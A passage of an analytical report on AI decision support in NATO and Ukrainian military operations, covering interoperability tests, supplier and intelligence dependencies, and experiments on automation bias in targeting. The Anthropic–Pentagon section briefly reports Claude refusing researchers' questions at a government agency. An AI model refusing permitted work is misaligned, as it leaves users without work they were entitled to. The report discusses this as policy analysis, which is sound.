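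Maven reached full technical operational capability while CWIX was still under way, but the announcement from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre does not mention FMN. AFCEA later described the task force as still pursuing NATO's standardisation agreements. NATO does not appear to have announced FMN certification since then, so Maven's compliance remains unconfirmed.

### Delta's tests with NATO systems

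Delta has a longer public record of such tests, even though Ukraine is not a NATO member. Ukraine has been working on interoperability at CWIX since 2018. It tested one standard in each of its first three years, then four in 2023 and five in 2024, when the tests covered 13 of the exercise's focus areas.

In the main test in 2023, Delta exchanged data over Link 16 and connected with 15 systems from ten countries, The Kyiv Independent's *Minister* reported. Three of those systems were NATO's own, according to Militarnyi's *Delta system has proven its compatibility with Link 16* (2023). This is useful for Ukraine, which receives equipment from many donors. But Link 16 carries only processed tracks, so Delta can't use it to pool an ally's raw radar data with its own.

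In September 2026 Ukraine used Delta at REPMUS, a naval exercise off Portugal with about 300 uncrewed systems. The Ukrainian defence ministry reported that Delta connected every drone and radar that transmitted data under STANAG 4817, a NATO standard for controlling uncrewed systems. It also reported no integration failures or interruptions, even when the connection was unstable. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajina se do NATO dostala zadními vrátky* (2026) points out that the ministry has an interest in a good result and that its announcement cites no assessment by the organisers.

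Delta has produced good test results, but a spokesperson for Allied Command Transformation told Janes that NATO had not adopted it, although it could potentially be used to plan joint operations.

### What AI adds to the problem

Coalitions had trouble sharing information long before AI, as *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) acknowledges, but AI may make the problem worse. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Major General Paul Lynch, who directs intelligence policy at NATO, gives the example of two members whose AI models were trained on different national image collections, with different labels and priorities. The two countries send a NATO commander intelligence reports that contradict each other. Lynch asks which report the commander should use, and with what confidence.

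Comparing the two models' confidence scores may not help the commander, because the same score can reflect different levels of accuracy. Suppose both models mark a vehicle as a missile launcher with 80 per cent confidence. The first model is right 80 times out of 100 when it gives this score. The second was trained mostly on desert images, and over snowy forest it is right only 55 times out of 100 when it gives the same score.

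Countries can also set different confidence thresholds for showing a detection. If one country displays everything above 50 per cent and another only detections above 90 per cent, an empty area on the map means different things depending on whose sensors cover it. Lynch wants common standards for documenting models, attributing their output to a source and deciding which confidence levels are usable in each situation. Some members, including the United States, already use AI to analyse imagery, while others are only beginning to consider basic questions about its use.

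Countries also have different rules about what their forces may attack. One ally might allow a strike on a fuel depot that another ally's rules forbid. If the first ally's software marks the depot as an approved target on the shared map, an officer from the second may wrongly think the approval covers their own forces. Coalition staff have tracked such national restrictions in "enormous spreadsheets", according to CSET's *Coalition Operations* (September 2026). Software could check a target against the restrictions much faster, but only after someone has turned each one into a rule a computer can apply. That is easy for a ban on crossing a border but hard for a restriction that depends on a commander's judgement.

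Model updates can cause confusion when countries install them at different times. If two countries share a detection model and one installs a new version on Monday, its map may relabel 12 trucks as rocket launchers overnight, while the other country's map still shows trucks. Staff then have to find out whether the enemy has moved, the new version has corrected an old mistake, or it has introduced a new one.

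An annual exercise can't keep up with such changes. NATO Allied Command Transformation plans a platform called INSPECT that would continuously check whether software conforms to NATO's standards. It would catch an update that makes a system send messages in the wrong format, but would probably miss one that makes it report trucks as launchers in the correct format.

### One report counted twice

A shared picture can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a commander thinks a missile launcher is as likely as not to be in a wood, and a Finnish patrol then reports one there. If such a report is four times as likely when a launcher is there as when it is not, the odds rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

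The report then reaches the Swedish and Norwegian systems, and each passes it on to the allied headquarters under its own name. The software there treats them as independent sightings and multiplies the likelihood ratios:

1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

| What the headquarters receives | Probability it calculates | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| The patrol's report once | 80% | 80% |
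| The same report from two allied systems | 94% | 80% |
| The same report from three allied systems | 98% | 80% |

At 94 per cent, the commander expects about one such report in 17 to be wrong, but one in five is. Nobody has misjudged the patrol, and every message arrived intact. The arithmetic is the same as for the three radars, but multiplying was correct there because each country had its own echo.

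The obvious remedy is an identifier that stays with the original report, so that the software can recognise copies. AI makes copies harder to recognise if it rewrites the report along the way. A Swedish summary might mention "a probable launcher", while a Norwegian summary of the same report lists a vehicle type and a grid reference. If the identifier is lost when the model writes its summary, neither the software nor an officer can easily tell that both summaries come from one report.

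Evidence can also partly overlap. Two national models may analyse the same commercial satellite image and both find a launcher. The second result adds some evidence, because the models could have disagreed, but less than a second image would. The right probability is probably between 80 and 94 per cent, and finding it requires knowing how often the two models make the same mistakes. A system that deletes anything resembling a duplicate has the opposite fault, because it could discard a genuine second sighting and leave the commander with an estimate of 80 per cent when the evidence supports 94.

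### Experiments in Latvia

NATO has been testing ways to connect systems faster in Latvia, where it sees cheap drones as an urgent threat. In August 2026, 650 people from 24 nations joined an exercise called Baltic Trust. Engineers used SAPIENT, a British protocol that lets radars, jammers and command systems from different manufacturers send their data to one place. SAPIENT had linked more than 70 systems in earlier trials, according to Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* (2026), but it is still going through NATO's multi-year process to become an alliance standard.

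A larger series of experiments followed in October at the Ādaži and Sēlija bases, covering digital networks, defence against drones, and targeting. It ended with a demonstration called FUSE on 29 and 30 October. More than 30 countries and 100 companies took part, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*. One aim of the targeting programme is to cut the time between information and decision by more than half, while people keep authority over each engagement. Judging systems on speed alone could favour one that delivers doubtful reports sooner without making them more reliable.

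Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reports that at FUSE, NATO also tried to show how AI could connect different command systems as an alternative to standardisation agreements. This is attractive because an agreement can take years, while a drone design can change in weeks. However, the AI has to infer what each field in a message means, and it can get this wrong. If one system gives a drone's altitude as 3,000 feet and the AI treats the figure as metres, the drone appears more than three times too high, but the message still looks valid. It might be safer to have AI draft the conversion and engineers test it before anyone relies on it.

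Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, expects units on the eastern flank to have a multinational system against drone swarms in 2027. NATO still has to assess the findings from tests in Latvia and agree on next steps with its members, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*.

### Are the obstacles political or technical?

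The coalition study by CSET examines four uses of AI decision support: building a common operational picture, supporting joint targeting decisions, speeding up the release of information to foreign partners, and translating between languages. It finds advantages in each and concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic, such as limits on information sharing, differing security standards, and a lack of trust in both partners and technology.

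CSET writes that security accreditation can take 18 months on American networks, whereas NATO's Maven received initial accreditation after six months and full approval after a year. One product is weak evidence, but it suggests that accreditation can move faster when an organisation wants it to. Lynch expects most progress to come from governance, and says that commercial satellite data still mostly enter NATO through exceptions and workarounds.

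Some problems that look technical also have political causes. Major General John Phillips, head of communications at US European Command in Stuttgart, complained that the command's version of Maven does its computing in Ohio and stores its data in Pennsylvania. A request from Germany therefore goes to Ohio, then to Pennsylvania for the data, and back through Ohio to Stuttgart. Moving the servers closer is a well-understood job. Phillips blamed bad policy and an architecture his command had been given.

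The obstacles to improving Link 16 are both technical and political. Its limit on raw data came from the computers of its time, and today's computers could handle far more. But replacing the equipment in thousands of aircraft, ships and batteries would take money, engineering and agreement among many governments. At CWIX, engineers also find faults that political agreement alone could not fix.

CSET's conclusion applies least well to AI detections. Even if governments agreed that every model must report a confidence score, an 80 from one country's model would not mean the same as an 80 from another's. Making the scores comparable would require testing the models on the same images, taken from places where the alliance expects to operate, and repeating the tests after each update. Estimating how much two models' errors overlap is also a statistical problem, although governments could make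 it easier by giving researchers access to the data.

CSET's use of Maven as its example throughout may have influenced its finding, because American commands already use that system widely. When the software basically works, most of the remaining obstacles will be political. A study of the systems that failed to connect at CWIX might have ranked technical faults higher.

Political obstacles can also create technical ones. CSET warns that doubts about American suppliers and American support for allies are leading countries to seek AI systems under their own control, which gives the alliance more systems to connect.

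## What happens if a supplier or an ally withdraws access?

Countries that want AI systems under their own control are preparing for a foreign company or government to stop cooperating. A headquarters with AI decision support may depend on others for four things: the software licence and its updates, the AI model inside the software, the cloud servers and satellite links that carry the data, and the intelligence the software displays. Securing one does little to protect the others.

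| Dependency | Who can withdraw it | How soon users notice | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence and updates | The supplier, or its government through export rules | Weeks or months, if the software runs on the customer's own servers | One to two years, under current German and Dutch plans |
| AI model | The supplier through its terms of use, or a government that bans the supplier | At once if it runs on the supplier's servers, otherwise when it needs an update | Another model, plus months of testing and changes |
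| Cloud and satellite links | The operator, or a government with power over it | Minutes to hours | Local servers for the cloud; nothing yet equals Starlink |
| Intelligence data | The ally that collects them | At the next attack, or when the next target list fails to arrive | Satellites and analysts that Europe largely lacks |

The entries on satellite links and intelligence follow Ukraine's experience since 2025. Those on software and models are partly estimates.

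### The intelligence pause of March 2025

The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine on 5 March 2025. It had just frozen military aid too, in an effort to push Kyiv into quick negotiations with Russia, The Kyiv Independent (2025) reported. Sharing resumed about six days later, around 11 March.

Accounts differ on which US support stopped. A US official told Good Morning America (2025) that Washington had scaled back support for offensive operations but that "defensive intelligence sharing continues". A Ukrainian government source said Ukraine could no longer detect approaching Russian aircraft, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

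The loss of target coordinates is better documented. Ukrainian officers said that American coordinates for HIMARS, a precision rocket launcher, had stopped arriving, the Daily Herald reported. One officer in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine had partly occupied since August 2024, received his last coordinate on 3 March for a long-range drone strike, two days before the cutoff officially began. The launchers still worked, but their crews knew of fewer targets. The American company Maxar also restricted access to its satellite images. Ukraine had two satellites of its own and one from Germany, but Maxar's images were far more comprehensive, and France could offer only limited help, The Kyiv Independent reported.

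The pause's effect on the fighting is harder to establish. Five senior Western and Ukrainian officials and officers told *Time* that it had helped Russian forces advance. Yet the Ukrainian military reported little effect at the front in the first days, and experts expected more harm to cities. By 12 March Russia had retaken slightly more than 70 per cent of the 514 square miles that Ukraine held in Kursk at its peak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk*. But Ukraine had been losing ground there since August, so that figure covers more than six months of fighting. The simultaneous halt in arms deliveries also makes it harder to isolate the effect of losing intelligence. The pause lasted only six days, so some units could have managed on what they already knew.

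An ally that stops sharing data can also forbid other countries to pass it on. *US Hits Pause On Intelligence-Sharing With Ukraine* cites a report in Britain's *Daily Mail* that Washington had forbidden the United Kingdom to forward American intelligence to Kyiv. If that is correct, a Nordic country that receives American data through another ally could lose that route as well.

### Missing alarms in October 2026

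On the evening of 12 October 2026, five Russian missiles hit Kyiv before any siren or mobile alert sounded. Ukraine relies on American warnings of missile launches, which come largely from satellites that detect the heat of a launch. The warnings failed for three attacks within a week, and on 20 October President Zelenskyy said that the United States had restored them (Murdoch, 2026, *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*).

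It remains unclear whether the United States withheld missile warnings from Ukraine. Washington had threatened to suspend intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian energy sites. *Ukraine suspects US restricting intelligence sharing on Russian Attacks*, by Drozdiak, McBride and Krasnolutska, reports that Ukrainian officials became more suspicious when one evening's first wave of missiles came without a warning and a later wave came with one. American officials denied any change in policy and blamed bad weather for one of the failures. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian missiles slip through Kyiv's air defenses without warning* (2026) found no evidence of a deliberate cut. In it, Fabian Hoffmann of the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies explains that dense and unusually high cloud can hide a launch from satellites.

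To the recipient, a missing warning looks the same as no threat, so operators may make an error of omission, failing to act because no alert prompted them. Civil defence would also be affected, since Sweden's SE-Alert could reach every compatible phone in Stockholm and still send nothing if nobody had told its operators about a launch. A regular test signal would show that the feed was working, but not whether an ally was withholding selected warnings.

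Ukraine lost some of its satellite communications in the same week. It uses Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink, to connect moving vehicles and drones. On the night of 14 October, without notice, Starshield terminals began losing their connection at speeds above about 160 kilometres per hour. Troops had to cancel missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The article cites a defence ministry source who considered the problem solved within days, but the speed limit stayed until 24 October, and Ukraine reported new disruptions in November.

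Ukraine did not know whom to persuade. Reuters' sources said the order came from the White House, while *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources said it came from SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, according to the Reuters explainer *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* Each side said publicly that only the other could have made the decision. Musk later wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms of service by using it for offensive drone strikes, according to The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026). *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* (Lastovyria, 2026) reports that Ukraine's drone interception rate fell only minimally during the slowdown, so by that measure the damage was smaller than the alarm suggested.

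### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest dispute over an AI supplier's terms of use involves Anthropic, the American company whose Claude models the American version of Maven has relied on. During talks on a $200 million contract, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.

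On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep the company's products out of contractors' work. Anthropic sued in two courts. Meanwhile, its rival OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

Two courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California found the first unlawful and said it was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. It found no link between that designation and the statements, and held that the law did not require malicious intent. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling was still in force in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills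 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis that is critical of the decision.

Part of the case concerned what a supplier can do to a model after delivery. S&P Global reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the California court the company could not alter Claude or block access to it once it ran on government systems, and that the government did not dispute this. But the government worried about future updates, and the appeals court accepted that concern, partly because Anthropic trained the model. The Pentagon also cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic considered a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

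A military user could therefore lose a working model if the company objects to a use or declines to supply the next version, or if the government bans the company. Even a government that wants to stop using a model may need time to do so. The Pentagon kept using Claude after the designation and set 30 September, almost seven months later, as its deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity. The lawsuits may explain some of the delay, but another supplier had been ready since the spring.

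The ban can also affect allies because it may cover subcontractors outside the United States. A Norwegian company might then have to remove Claude from its work on an American defence contract, even if the Norwegian armed forces were content with the model.

### The European argument over Palantir

The Pentagon has argued about Anthropic, as Europeans have about Palantir, that whoever trains and updates a system keeps some power over its users. General Patrick Justel of the French Army asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly". He said European partners had told the French that those partners chose it because they had no alternative, Defense News reported. German Vice Admiral Thomas Daum has ruled out giving company staff access to national datasets.

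Export law can also create dependence. American arms-export rules covered the mission-planning software and data for the Storm Shadow cruise missiles that Britain and France gave Ukraine. According to ECFR, Ukraine therefore needed American approval to fire them at targets inside Russia, and at first could not. The same rules could restrict exports of European drones built around American software.

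NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, defends Maven on its performance. He told Reuters that he had yet to find anything else that could combine such diverse data as flexibly, according to CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*. Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported its introduction at NATO, 24 Канал reported, though the Dutch now want a European alternative. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, has called Europe's move away from American technology reckless, according to Oren's *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (2026).

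The defenders' best argument is that a national system might not be ready in time. NATO officials have said that Russia could mount a large-scale attack on allied territory as early as 2029. A national system that enters service in 2028 would leave its users about a year to learn it and connect it to their allies' systems.

"There are no kill switches," Palantir's international chief, Louis Mosley, replied in October 2026, saying that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off and that customers could run it without Palantir's help. Company staff who do assist are citizens of the customer's country with security clearance, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). On open interfaces, Palantir says it would welcome a connection to France's Arcadia or any other national system. In its reply, as quoted by Defense News,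 NATO's military headquarters addressed interoperability and national choice but not who controls the data.

Mosley's promise covers only the first row of the table. Software that nobody can switch off still needs security updates, and even an up-to-date copy of Maven would be of little use without satellite images. NATO could test the promise by running the system for a month without company staff or outside connections, and a published result would be better evidence than the seller's assurance.

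Most of NATO's contract with Palantir for Maven is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how NATO could leave it. Reports conflict even on the price. Euronews reported that Palantir won a €480 million tender, while The Next Web wrote that neither side had disclosed the value. Owning the raw data would be only a first step in leaving, because staff also build applications and links between records inside Maven, and might have to rebuild them elsewhere.

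### Cost, delay and performance of the alternatives

National systems are the closest option to a full replacement. France plans to award some Arcadia contracts by the end of 2026 and to have a field-ready version by mid-2027. Germany wants to deploy a data platform from 2027, and Palantir is not on its shortlist. A person familiar with the selection told Reuters that the candidates would not match Palantir but should achieve about 80 per cent of what Germany needs within a year. The Dutch procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, says Europe has the knowledge but it is "very fragmented". CNA gives no prices for these systems.

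Arcadia's design addresses the cloud problem too. Its command posts would use networked servers in the field, so if some lost contact, the rest could keep working. Justel also says this design is easier to implement, but France has published no measured comparison with Maven.

Whether 80 per cent is enough depends on the risk of losing the better system. Give a foreign system a value of 100 when it works and a national one a value of 80. Let *p* be the chance that the foreign system is unavailable in the crisis, and *f* the value of what staff can still do without it:

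expected value of the foreign system = 100 × (1 − *p*) + *f* × *p*

If staff manage only 30 without it, the national system becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds about 29 per cent. With a well-rehearsed fallback procedure worth 60, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. The calculation overstates the national system's value by assuming that it is certain to work, and a system that provides "80 per cent of what is needed" may lack the one function that a brigade cannot do without. *p* should also be the chance of losing access during a confrontation with Russia, which may differ greatly from the chance in an ordinary year.

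Open standards make it easier to change supplier later, but they do not provide replacement software. ECFR wants the source code of shared command systems to be open to all participating governments, and a multinational authority to manage certification and updates. It accepts that a separate European architecture would be expensive. ECFR also shows that the label "open source" does not guarantee full access to the code or shared control of it, using the example of the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating drones. The US Air Force manages its updates, and European manufacturers say they cannot see substantial parts of the code.

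Open-weight models are AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a copy and run it on local servers. A supplier can stop releasing new versions but can't take back the copy. The main costs are computers, testing and skilled staff. The download is quick, but security approval for a classified network takes longer; NATO's Maven needed a year for full accreditation. Such a model could keep summarising reports during a cut-off, but would not supply the satellite images or warnings. It would need testing on the staff's own tasks, since a general ranking is a poor guide to how well it handles Swedish military orders.

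### Orders typed into a commercial model

Running a model locally also reduces a confidentiality risk. When an officer pastes a movement order into a commercial chatbot, the text normally goes to the supplier's servers. The contract determines how long the supplier keeps the text, which employees can read it and whether the supplier may train new models on it. Regardless of the contract, an intruder might steal it. Trabucco and Larsen list data governance among their concerns about commercial "black box" models and cloud systems.

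Civil staff can expose military plans without ever seeing a classified document. If a municipal planner uses one chatbot account for a hospital request, a fuel order and a road notice, the account's history will contain details that are harmless on their own but together can reveal an allied brigade's movements.

Keeping the model on a closed military network prevents the text from reaching the supplier, but secrets can still spread within the network. If the model can search every file, its summary may include information that the officer reading it has no right to access. The search tool therefore has to apply each user's permissions before the model reads anything. The municipality and the port company are outside the closed network, so their staff still need an approved tool if they are to stop using public ones.

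## Do users trust AI advice too much in experiments?

Researchers have tested how members of the public, American cadets, Israeli military personnel and Australian trainee officers respond to AI advice in military settings. The results are mixed, partly because some experiments count how often people follow wrong advice, while others compare how people respond to an AI system and to a human analyst.

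### Identifying an aircraft with help

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest test. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including about 1,000 in Sweden, judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants began with five untimed practice rounds, with immediate feedback on whether they were right.

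In the ten test rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden. The last five rounds were harder than the first five. After their first answer, participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as having undergone "extensive testing and training" and others as still going through it. In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

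The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human, how well tested they described it as being, and whether its advice was right. Any difference in how people treated AI and human advice therefore can't come from one being more accurate. But the advice was right only about half the time, no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers, and a military would be unlikely to keep using a tool that inaccurate. The experiment also shows only how people treat an adviser that is new to them, and they may behave differently with a tool they have used for months.

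### A little knowledge of AI

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Advice that is randomly right or wrong differs from the first answer about half the time, so participants probably changed their answer in nearly half of the rounds where the advice differed from it.

How often participants changed their answer after AI advice depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured that background with an index that combines factual knowledge, familiarity with the subject and experience of using AI or writing software. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that people with the least background changed their answer 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25 per cent among people with more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

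Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more have learned its limits.

The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Its peak is close to the average score on the index, so "a little knowledge" describes a typical participant. Only 25 of more than 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the estimate for the best-informed people is based on very few of them. More importantly, the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right after good advice, which don't show too much trust in the AI.

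In a more relevant analysis, Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had scored poorly during practice and checked whether the changes they made after AI advice were improvements. About half were improvements among people with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at judging when to follow its advice, although they may also have paid closer attention to the task.

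People's own skill at the task also matters. Participants averaged 53 per cent correct in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Some apparent over-reliance may therefore be a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

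### Cadets and civilians of the same age

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

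| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected right advice, as the study counts it | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Model's estimate of how often people follow wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The model's estimates of how often participants followed wrong advice are about twice as high as the simple percentages because they use a different denominator. Kahn and colleagues describe the rounds counted in the simple percentages as those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. These include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The cadets' 20 errors are 3.9 per cent of all 516 rounds, but about 8 per cent of the roughly 258 in which the AI was wrong. The model's estimates cover only rounds with wrong advice, so 8.3 and 18.2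 per cent are the better estimates of over-reliance. Chance would not easily produce such a large difference between the groups.

The figures for rejecting right advice need the same correction, but the result is implausible. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, their 229 rejections amount to 89 per cent. The AI could have contradicted the cadets in all 229 only if their first answers were wrong in at least 89 per cent of the rounds where it was right, yet they got 77 per cent right in practice.

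The explanation seems to be that the study counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which gives about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the number in the table. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580.

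If that is what happened, the figure of about 45 per cent is a very poor measure of algorithm aversion, which undermines the study's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate users' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answer.

The same problem would make the estimates for wrong advice too low, because people whose first answer was already wrong had no right answer to give up. During practice, the cadets got 77 per cent right and the civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers were as accurate as that, the cadets would have given up a right answer about 10 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the civilians about 35 per cent. On these rough figures, the cadets still have the clear advantage that the study reports.

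### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task. They were also more often male and all came from one institution in one country. They volunteered for a small course bonus, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey.

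The cadets still did better after the model adjusted for several of these differences, including practice scores and background in AI. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. However, the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall in errors with AI background, and could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country study.

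The surveys were also three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they accept that some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background come from the spread of AI tools since 2022. Civilians tested in 2025 might have been more careful after seeing chatbots make mistakes, or more trusting after finding them useful.

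The test also covered only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. It could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change their answer only when advice appeared.

### Does it help to say that a tool has been tested?

The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The civilians' rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The study's summary tables give higher overall rates than these, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

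Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of better-calibrated trust. It is reasonable to give more weight to a tool that has passed thorough tests, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one. The cadets had calibrated their trust to a description, which works only if the description is accurate. Military users could likewise read too much into the announcement of NATO Maven's full technical operational capability.

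In the nine-country study, participants were slightly more likely to change their answers after AI advice when the system was described as well tested. The rate rose by just under 2 percentage points, about half the effect of moving to the harder rounds. The description made hardly any difference to people with little general trust in AI, but those who trusted AI more were noticeably more willing to follow a system described as well tested.

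In the comparison with West Point, it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI, and neither the cadets nor the civilians followed AI advice significantly more often than human advice. Across the full nine-country sample, people were most willing to follow a human when the adviser was described as well tested, but preferred the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. The aircraft test may therefore reveal more about how people take advice in general than about a particular tendency to trust AI.

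### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa and two colleagues, comes closer to a real military decision. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and civilian property).

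The researchers call this algorithm aversion and found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky adds that it is a single study with clear limitations. Both he and the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, give the direction of the effects but not their size. A gap of 2 percentage points in approvals would matter much less than one of 20.

Even a large gap between how often people accept human and AI advice would not show that they trust the AI too little. Suppose officers approve 80 of 100 strikes proposed by human analysts and 70 of 100 proposed by the AI. They are warier of the AI, but if only 60 of the AI's 100 targets are lawful, they have still approved at least ten strikes they should have rejected. Whether they trust the AI too much depends on its accuracy, which a comparison with human analysts doesn't measure.

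When participants received more detailed information, the gap between the AI system and the human officers disappeared. According to the abstract, explainable AI features, which help users see why a system recommends something, also led to more thoughtful evaluations. But the gap probably closed because people approved more of the AI's strikes, which is an improvement only if the explanations helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones. If both came with equally convincing explanations, people could approve more of both.

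In their review of earlier research, Kahn and colleagues write that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or demand too much mental effort, particularly among people who know little about AI. Explanations that prompt users to check the advice independently seem to work better. For a strike, this could mean showing the officer the drone image and its date, which give them much more to check than a fluent paragraph on why the building is probably a headquarters.

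The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Participants therefore knew that no one would die, which may have made them more careless or more eager to appear careful. They also had no commander demanding more targets, so their caution does not necessarily contradict reports of hurried approvals in Gaza.

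Another laboratory study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found that people trusted AI advice too much when distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty. The advice came from a humanlike robot, and in the first experiment it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or appeared on a screen. This finding is compatible with the Israeli result, because people who are unsure what they have seen may defer to a machine and still defer more readily to an experienced human officer.

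### Labels on a gunner's screen

In an Australian experiment, AI had no clear effect in either direction. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. The participants played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance team 500 metres away. In each of 12 film clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger approached or walked past the team, and the participants had to decide whether to shoot. They could shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

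Some clips had labels on the objects shown, and some of those labels were wrong. The researchers made the labels look like the output of Athena AI, an Australian product that detects and classifies objects, but did not use the product. The labels described what was in the picture without recommending what to do, so they were a weaker form of advice than the AI's answer in the aircraft test.

Participants made statistically similar decisions whether the labels were right, wrong or absent. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes more than the software. They add that some may have ignored the labels because the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong.

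Participants sometimes misjudged what they saw. In one series of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If we read the published estimates as an ordinary logistic regression, participants watching the clearer footage made the right choice about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when he had a camera. This means that in most of the camera clips they shot someone who posed no threat. A correct label from the software could have prevented some of those mistakes if participants had followed it.

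In the other series, participants were right more than 90 per cent of the time whether the stranger carried a gun or a phone, so the labels could not have improved their accuracy much. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Within the usual margin of error, correct labels could have raised the share of right decisions in the clearer camera clips from 29 to about 38 per cent.

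### What emergency dispatchers did

The ambulance trials in Sweden and Denmark had fewer users than the aircraft test, but those users were professionals dealing with real patients. Dispatchers in the Swedish trial by Spangler and colleagues usually followed the tool, but they would often have chosen the same patient without it, so this doesn't mean that the tool changed most of their decisions.

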